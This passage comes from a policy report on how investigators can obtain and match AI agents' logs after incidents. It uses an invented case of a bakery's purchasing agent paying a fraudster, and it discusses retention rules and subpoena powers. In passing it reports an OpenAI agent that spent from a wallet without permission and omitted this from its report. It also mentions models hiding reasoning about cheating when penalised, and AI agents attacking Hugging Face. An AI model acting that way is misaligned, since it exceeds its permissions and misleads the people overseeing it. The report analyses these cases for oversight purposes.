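A subpoena matters when a company has the log but won't share it, or offers only a summary. A board that relies on voluntary cooperation also has reason to investigate companies that are likely to cooperate, and to avoid questions that might make them stop. The board resisted that pressure in its 2024 report, but Microsoft was a major government supplier with strong reasons to cooperate. An AI developer facing lawsuits from several states might refuse.

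The department dismissed all the board's members, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies, in January 2025. An executive order had created the board, so the department didn't need Congress's consent. A board established by law would be harder to disband, although a government could still leave its seats empty.

NIST mostly writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies, but it also investigates building collapses. Congress gave it subpoena power for that work in 2002, in a law that could serve as a model for an AI accident board at NIST. The law also keeps NIST's reports out of damages suits, much like the rule for the NTSB.

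Whichever department housed it, an AI board would most need two powers. The first is to order a company to preserve its logs as soon as the board learns of an incident, on the same day and before deciding whether to investigate. The second is to demand those logs from everyone who holds part of them, including cloud hosts and tool suppliers. Neither of the two House reporting bills provides both powers.

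### Arguments for and against

Supporters want experts to establish the facts quickly. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, argues that the United States has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. The Hugging Face attack supports the case for expertise in particular. METR's researchers could interpret transcripts that Alabama treated like office documents in its subpoena, and a permanent board would know what to ask for.

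Opponents can reply that the government should first use the laws it has. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members at a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December indicated that existing legislation might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyberattacks. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports Republican complaints that federal agencies aren't enforcing existing laws.

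Alabama and California already had subpoena powers, and a new federal subpoena would also need a court to enforce it. But even with stronger enforcement, existing laws would still require an official to connect an incident to something like consumer deception, and they wouldn't require a developer to report the incident or keep the log.

Cost is a weaker objection. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse one unusually large incident. Ten investigations of that size a year would cost $4 million in computing, plus the salaries of highly paid experts. That is little compared with what the largest developers spend, and the FRONTIER Act already proposes charging them fees to run its register of developers. Hiring the experts would be harder, because they could earn far more at the companies they investigate.

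The risk of leaks is more serious. Transcripts of AI agents that broke into a company may show other attackers how to do it, and a board's files would attract hackers. Government departments do lose data. In October 2026, for example, a leak exposed the contact details of Homeland Security personnel. The best protection is to copy as little as possible. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require the auditors who check their compliance to read sensitive material on the premises and take no copies, and a board could work the same way. It would still need a few copies in case the developer's own version disappeared.

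A new board might also add another overlapping investigation. State, federal and European authorities have already questioned OpenAI since the attack on Hugging Face, and its engineers can't explain the same transcripts to all of them at once. But a board could reduce the duplication if it collected the technical evidence once and shared it with the others. For incident reports, SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let state offices accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, though New York also requires a copy of each report. Congress therefore doesn't need to override state law just to spare developers from filing three different reports.

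Finally, companies may write less down if they expect investigators to read it. This risk is serious for internal emails and candid analyses of what went wrong, but smaller for agents' logs, which software creates automatically and developers need for debugging. A developer might still delete logs sooner or stop storing the chain of thought, so a law that lets officials demand logs should also set a minimum retention period. Congress could protect a company's explanations from use in lawsuits, as it does with the NTSB's reports, without protecting the logs.

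### The new Congress in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The sponsors of both House reporting bills are Republicans, who will be in the minority, but the FRONTIER Act has Democratic support and could return in some form. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a September report that Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill.

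Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. A bill that Democrats passed without Republican help would probably fail. The most likely compromise would combine federal reporting with limits on state laws, as the FRONTIER Act does. Investigators would gain from it only if the federal government's access to logs were at least as good as the access the states had given up.

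Congress can also investigate without passing a law. House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies, according to Johnson, and from January they will chair the committees that can issue subpoenas. A committee could ask for the Hugging Face transcripts directly, and would only have to connect them to a subject Congress could legislate on.

A committee can publish what it receives, including trade secrets, so OpenAI would have reason to worry about secrecy. If the company refused to comply with a subpoena, the House could ask the Justice Department to prosecute it for contempt, but that department answers to the president. Congress can also go to court itself, though this can take months. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the classified advertising site Backpage in October 2015 and got a court order enforcing the subpoena ten months later.

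## An AI agent's mistake traced through four companies

A subpoena, even one from Congress, can get only the records its recipient has. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts in one place. But a business that uses an AI agent often relies on several companies' services, and each company keeps a different part of the log.

The following example is invented. A bakery in Oregon uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent is one company's product, runs on a second company's language model and pays through a third company's payment tool. On 2 March the bakery's owner tells the agent to pay the usual supplier a $48,000 deposit on an oven. The agent looks up the supplier's bank details and finds a fraudster's copy of the supplier's website, with a notice that the supplier has changed banks. It pays the fraudster and reports "Deposit sent to supplier". The owner discovers the mistake on 13 April, when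 the real supplier asks where the deposit is.

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, cites a scam-checking service's finding that ChatGPT had included copycat versions of a shoe brand's site in its answers to shoppers.

### What each log shows

| Company | What its log contains | How long it might last | What it can't show alone |
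|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | The owner's instruction, the agent's report, a bank statement | As long as the owner likes | What the agent read, or why it chose that account |
| Product company | The agent's standing instructions, what it read, its tool calls and the model's replies | Whatever the company decides | The model's readable reasoning, or where the money went next |
| Model company | Prompts, replies and chain of thought | Often 30 days, or no time at all under zero data retention | Whether the payment went through |
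| Payment company | Payee, amount, time and the credential the agent used | Five years, if US record-keeping rules for transfers of $3,000 or more apply | What the owner had told the agent to do |

The owner has the agent's report, which is wrong. Agents' reports can also leave things out. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that couldn't get free tokens to test a trading app and paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that the tokens had little real value, but that the model left the spending out of its report. An investigator should compare an agent's report with the payment record.

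The payment record may also fail to show what the user asked the agent to do. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, yet nothing in them connects the charge to the task. In the bakery's case, the payment company received a valid credential and an ordinary payment request, so it couldn't tell that the owner meant the money for someone else.

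The model company's copy will probably disappear first. With 30-day retention it would be gone by 1 April, 12 days before anybody knew about the mistake. It might never have existed, because zero data retention is becoming easier to get. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to back away from its 30-day requirement in September 2026 after customers objected.

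The product company's retention period is harder to predict. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of sessions that its agent apps run on users' machines, but 30 days for organisations with its US health privacy settings. Deleting one company's copy doesn't affect the others. OpenAI warns programmers that data sent to outside services falls under those services' retention policies.

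Even a surviving transcript may not include the false web page. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), an analyst works from a log of links to the pages an agent had read. A link is enough only while the page is online, and a fraudster would probably take the false page down within days.

### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's mistake into three groups, all of which could apply here:

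- System causes are part of how companies built the agent: its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. The product company may not have included a check on changed bank details.
- Contextual causes come from the task, the tools and the information available. The web page was false, the owner gave no account number, and the payment tool let the agent pay anyone.
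- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The agent may have missed the odd web address, believed the notice, or noticed the risk and paid without asking. The paper uses "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

Each group of causes calls for a different repair. The product company could add a check, the payment company could restrict payees, and the model company could train its model to be more suspicious. According to the paper, scaffolding logs help identify system causes, while the user's request and the outside information help identify contextual ones. The model's reasoning and actions help identify causes in all three groups, so the log that the model company deletes after 30 days is among the most informative.

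Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete inputs and outputs for every component of an agent, and extend the initial retention period if an investigation needs it. They suggest longer periods from the start for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases, which would cover the bakery's agent. They also recommend that companies record how the agent got access to each tool and each tool's state before and after use, and keep a history of changes to the system. They apply their framework to a single case, EchoLeak, using public information, so it is hard to say how well it would work with a full log.

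Pustozerova and colleagues studied what companies should report when somebody attacks an agent, as the fraudster arguably did here. Two editorial authors drew on contributions from 23 experts in universities and companies, each advising on their own field. The paper describes no survey or interview procedure, and the contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, so its list of what to report is expert advice and doesn't measure how far the experts agree.

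The experts want reports to include the agent's messages and reasoning, the data it read and changed, and where the data came from. Reports should also distinguish what an agent was able to do from what it did. This applies to both its tools and its autonomy. For example, the product might normally ask for approval of large payments, but the owner might have switched that off. The experts also want reports to include the agent's identity and permissions, the chain of delegation from the person who started the task, and any messages between agents.

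The paper adds the agent's memory to the information Ezell and colleagues ask for. Suppose the agent had read the false notice in January, saved the new account number and used it in March. The March transcript would show an agent correctly paying the account it had on file. Investigators would find the cause only if somebody had logged the change to the agent's memory.

A report this complete creates privacy problems. The bakery's transcript could contain customers' names, suppliers' prices and the credentials that let the agent pay. The experts also warn that an attacker could target a company that must report incidents to make it disclose its secrets. A competitor could submit carefully designed reports and compare them with published totals to infer details of someone else's incident. If companies use AI agents to write or analyse reports, attackers could manipulate those agents too.

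The paper suggests separating what a company logs from what it discloses, perhaps with different versions for the public, for reproducing the incident and for a court. It recommends that standard reports use broad categories instead of narrative text. That would protect the bakery's customers and still allow useful public statistics, but an investigator could learn almost nothing about this payment from a category such as "misleading web content" and would still need the log.

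### Identifiers that connect the logs

Even if all the logs survived, someone would still have to match them. The payment is easy to find by its date and amount, but the prompts are much harder because the model company's customer is the product company. The model company may never have heard of the bakery, and its log might contain thousands of requests a minute from the product company's account.

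A shared identifier would solve this. When the owner starts the task, the product company assigns it a unique number, which the agent attaches to every model call and payment request. Each company records the number with its own entries, so an investigator can later ask all of them for the records with that number.

The number has to be specific enough to identify a single agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that a version label or a digital fingerprint of the model's weights is only a partial identifier, because every agent from the same release shares it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends lasting identifiers for individual agents, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical ones apart.

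Identifying the agent doesn't establish what it was allowed to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for identifiers to come with credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent can't pass on. Fortune's article describes how this could work for payments. The agent's provider turns the user's request into precise limits, the user approves them, and the provider signs a record that other companies can check before they act. For the bakery, the limit might be one payment of $48,000 to the supplier's existing account. The payment tool would then have blocked the payment to the fraudster and prevented the loss.

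These schemes are still new, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* considered it too early to judge whether they would work at scale. They also pose a privacy risk, since a permanent identifier could let companies combine their records of everything a person's agents do. Using a new identifier for each task would reduce that risk. Chan and colleagues warn that if banks and other services accept only agents from certified companies, users may have to put up with those companies' intrusive logging.

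*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tracing agents without identifiers. An authority such as the police puts a distinctive phrase or code where the agent will read it, then asks the model company to search its logs for that text within a short period. The company can then find the account behind the agent. The method would have helped Hugging Face, which had no standard way to identify OpenAI from its attackers' traffic. In the bakery's case, the company could search for the fraudster's account number, because it must have passed through the model.

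### Four ways to demand the logs

No US accident board could investigate the bakery's loss, because it didn't happen in transport. If Congress created an AI board with powers like the NTSB's, it could open an investigation itself and demand records from all four companies. It would be unlikely to do so over a $48,000 loss, but it might if the same website had fooled hundreds of agents. By the time anyone noticed the pattern, the model company would have deleted the prompts and reasoning from the early cases, so the board would have to rely on the most recent ones.

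An incident reporting duty depends on a company to start the process, and none of these four would have to report the payment. California's law covers much more serious harm, and a purchasing agent wouldn't count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Even under a broader law, the model company and the payment company would have nothing to report, because each handled what looked like a normal request. Only the bakery knows that something went wrong. To be useful, a reporting duty would have to begin with the customer's complaint and require whichever company receives it to alert the others, so that they all preserve their logs. Otherwise the authorities might get one company's account of the mistake and none of the other companies' records.

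The bakery can start a lawsuit itself, which could give it access to all the logs. If it sued the product company, it could get that company's records through discovery and subpoena the other two companies for theirs. But the model company could lawfully have deleted its records by 1 April. Legal costs could also easily exceed $48,000, and the product company's contract may require private arbitration, which usually allows less discovery.

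The bakery might not need to prove exactly why the agent failed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on identifying one decisive actor later. If the contract made the product company responsible for payments to the wrong account, the bank statement and the owner's instruction could be enough evidence.

Without such a term, the dispute may depend on what the owner authorised. RUSI discusses a similar case under UK payment rules, in which a small business's agent pays a fraudster. The bank could argue that the business had authorised its agent to pay. The rules on reimbursing fraud victims cover people whom a fraudster deceives, but don't clearly cover software. The product company's log could help settle what the owner authorised, since it should show the limits the owner had set.

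A state attorney general or the FTC could subpoena all three suppliers without filing a lawsuit, but would have to connect the payment to a law it enforces. It might be able to do that if the product company had advertised that its agent verifies bank details. An agency would probably wait for more complaints, and after a month the model's reasoning could be gone in this case too. Financial regulators often have stronger powers over payment companies. The payment log is likely to last longest, but it contains the least about why the agent made its mistake.

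### A company abroad, or no company at all

Suppose the product company is German and has the only copy of the false web page's text. If the bakery sues the company in a US court with jurisdiction over it, the judge can order the company to produce files from Germany. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that US courts can do this without first using the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad.

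If the bakery sues the payment company instead, the German company is a foreign third party, and a US subpoena probably can't reach it. The court would have to send a request through the convention. This can take months, and many countries restrict requests for documents before a trial. European data protection law might also limit what the German company could send.

Prosecutors have a faster route within Europe. If the bakery were in France, they could use the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which was due to apply from August 2026. It lets them order certain service providers in other member states to hand over data, normally within ten days, but only in criminal cases. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an open question how the law should handle agents that operate across jurisdictions.

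The owner could also have built the agent herself with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it on the bakery's computer. The model company and product company would then have no logs. The bakery might have the complete transcript, including readable reasoning, if the software saved it. This helps the bakery when it is the victim, but if its agent had harmed someone else, the person with the most reason to delete the evidence would control it, and there might be no other copy.

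The method Chocron and colleagues propose doesn't work for such agents, because no outside company logs the model calls. Chan and colleagues suggest relying on the services these agents use. A payment company, for example, could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. Cloud companies could notice someone running large numbers of agents on rented computers, but not one agent in a bakery's back office. Open-weight models have one advantage for investigators, who can download the same version and repeat the task. METR's researchers could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

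### What a law could fix

Retention would be the easiest problem to fix. A law could require companies to keep logs for six months for any task in which an agent spends more than a set amount, and to stop deletion as soon as a customer disputes the payment. The bakery's prompts would then have survived. To protect privacy, the law could let the product company keep them encrypted, as long as an investigator could have them decrypted.

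An accident board for AI could close the gap in authority if its powers covered every company involved in a task, including suppliers that have never dealt with the victim. Obtaining logs from companies abroad would still require cooperation between governments.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that shared numbers and timestamps aren't enough without the content of each input and result, so a common format would need to include that content too. The paper also notes that a log of an agent's own model and tool calls doesn't capture messages between agents.

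The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would have the standards agency NIST identify or develop standards for verifying what a user has authorised and what an agent did, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Covered agents would generally have to keep real-time records of their actions. In a June draft, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) proposed giving those records to the user, unless the user had told the agent to delete them. However, the bill is about consumer-facing agents, so it may not cover a bakery's purchasing. Fortune notes that it also wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the companies' systems.

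### What a law could not fix alone

A law that requires companies to log more in future can't recover a web page that nobody saved. It also has little effect on people who run agents at home and don't know about it or ignore it.

The agent may also have chosen the fraudster's account without writing down why, in which case no subpoena could produce its reasoning. Lawmakers could require models to explain each payment, but the explanation might not match what caused the payment. Punishing developers for what their models write could make the evidence worse. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

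Investigators can sometimes find the cause of the mistake without the model's reasoning. If they have the exact inputs and the same model, they can run the task a hundred times with the false notice and a hundred times without it. If the agent pays the fraudster in 80 of the runs with the notice and in none of the runs without it, the notice almost certainly caused the mistake. The test wouldn't show whether the model had identified the risk.

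The amount of material is a problem even when the log comes from one company. The analyst in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* had the log of a single failed research task and the application's source code. The log recorded the agent's actions, but the analyst also had to trace them through the code, which left 1,518 possible starting points for the incident that would have taken hours to check by hand. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), written partly by researchers at METR and at government AI institutes in the UK and US, describes software for searching logs at scale but says the field still lacks a standard approach.

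Chocron and colleagues argue that existing methods work for individual incidents but are too slow when agents cause many, because each incident requires a separate investigation across several companies. A government could pay for more investigators and better software. Searching the logs before reading them would also help. If the model company searched its logs for the fraudster's account number, it could find other agents that had read the same notice, including some whose owners didn't yet know they had lost money. Under a 30-day policy, someone would have to request that search within a month.
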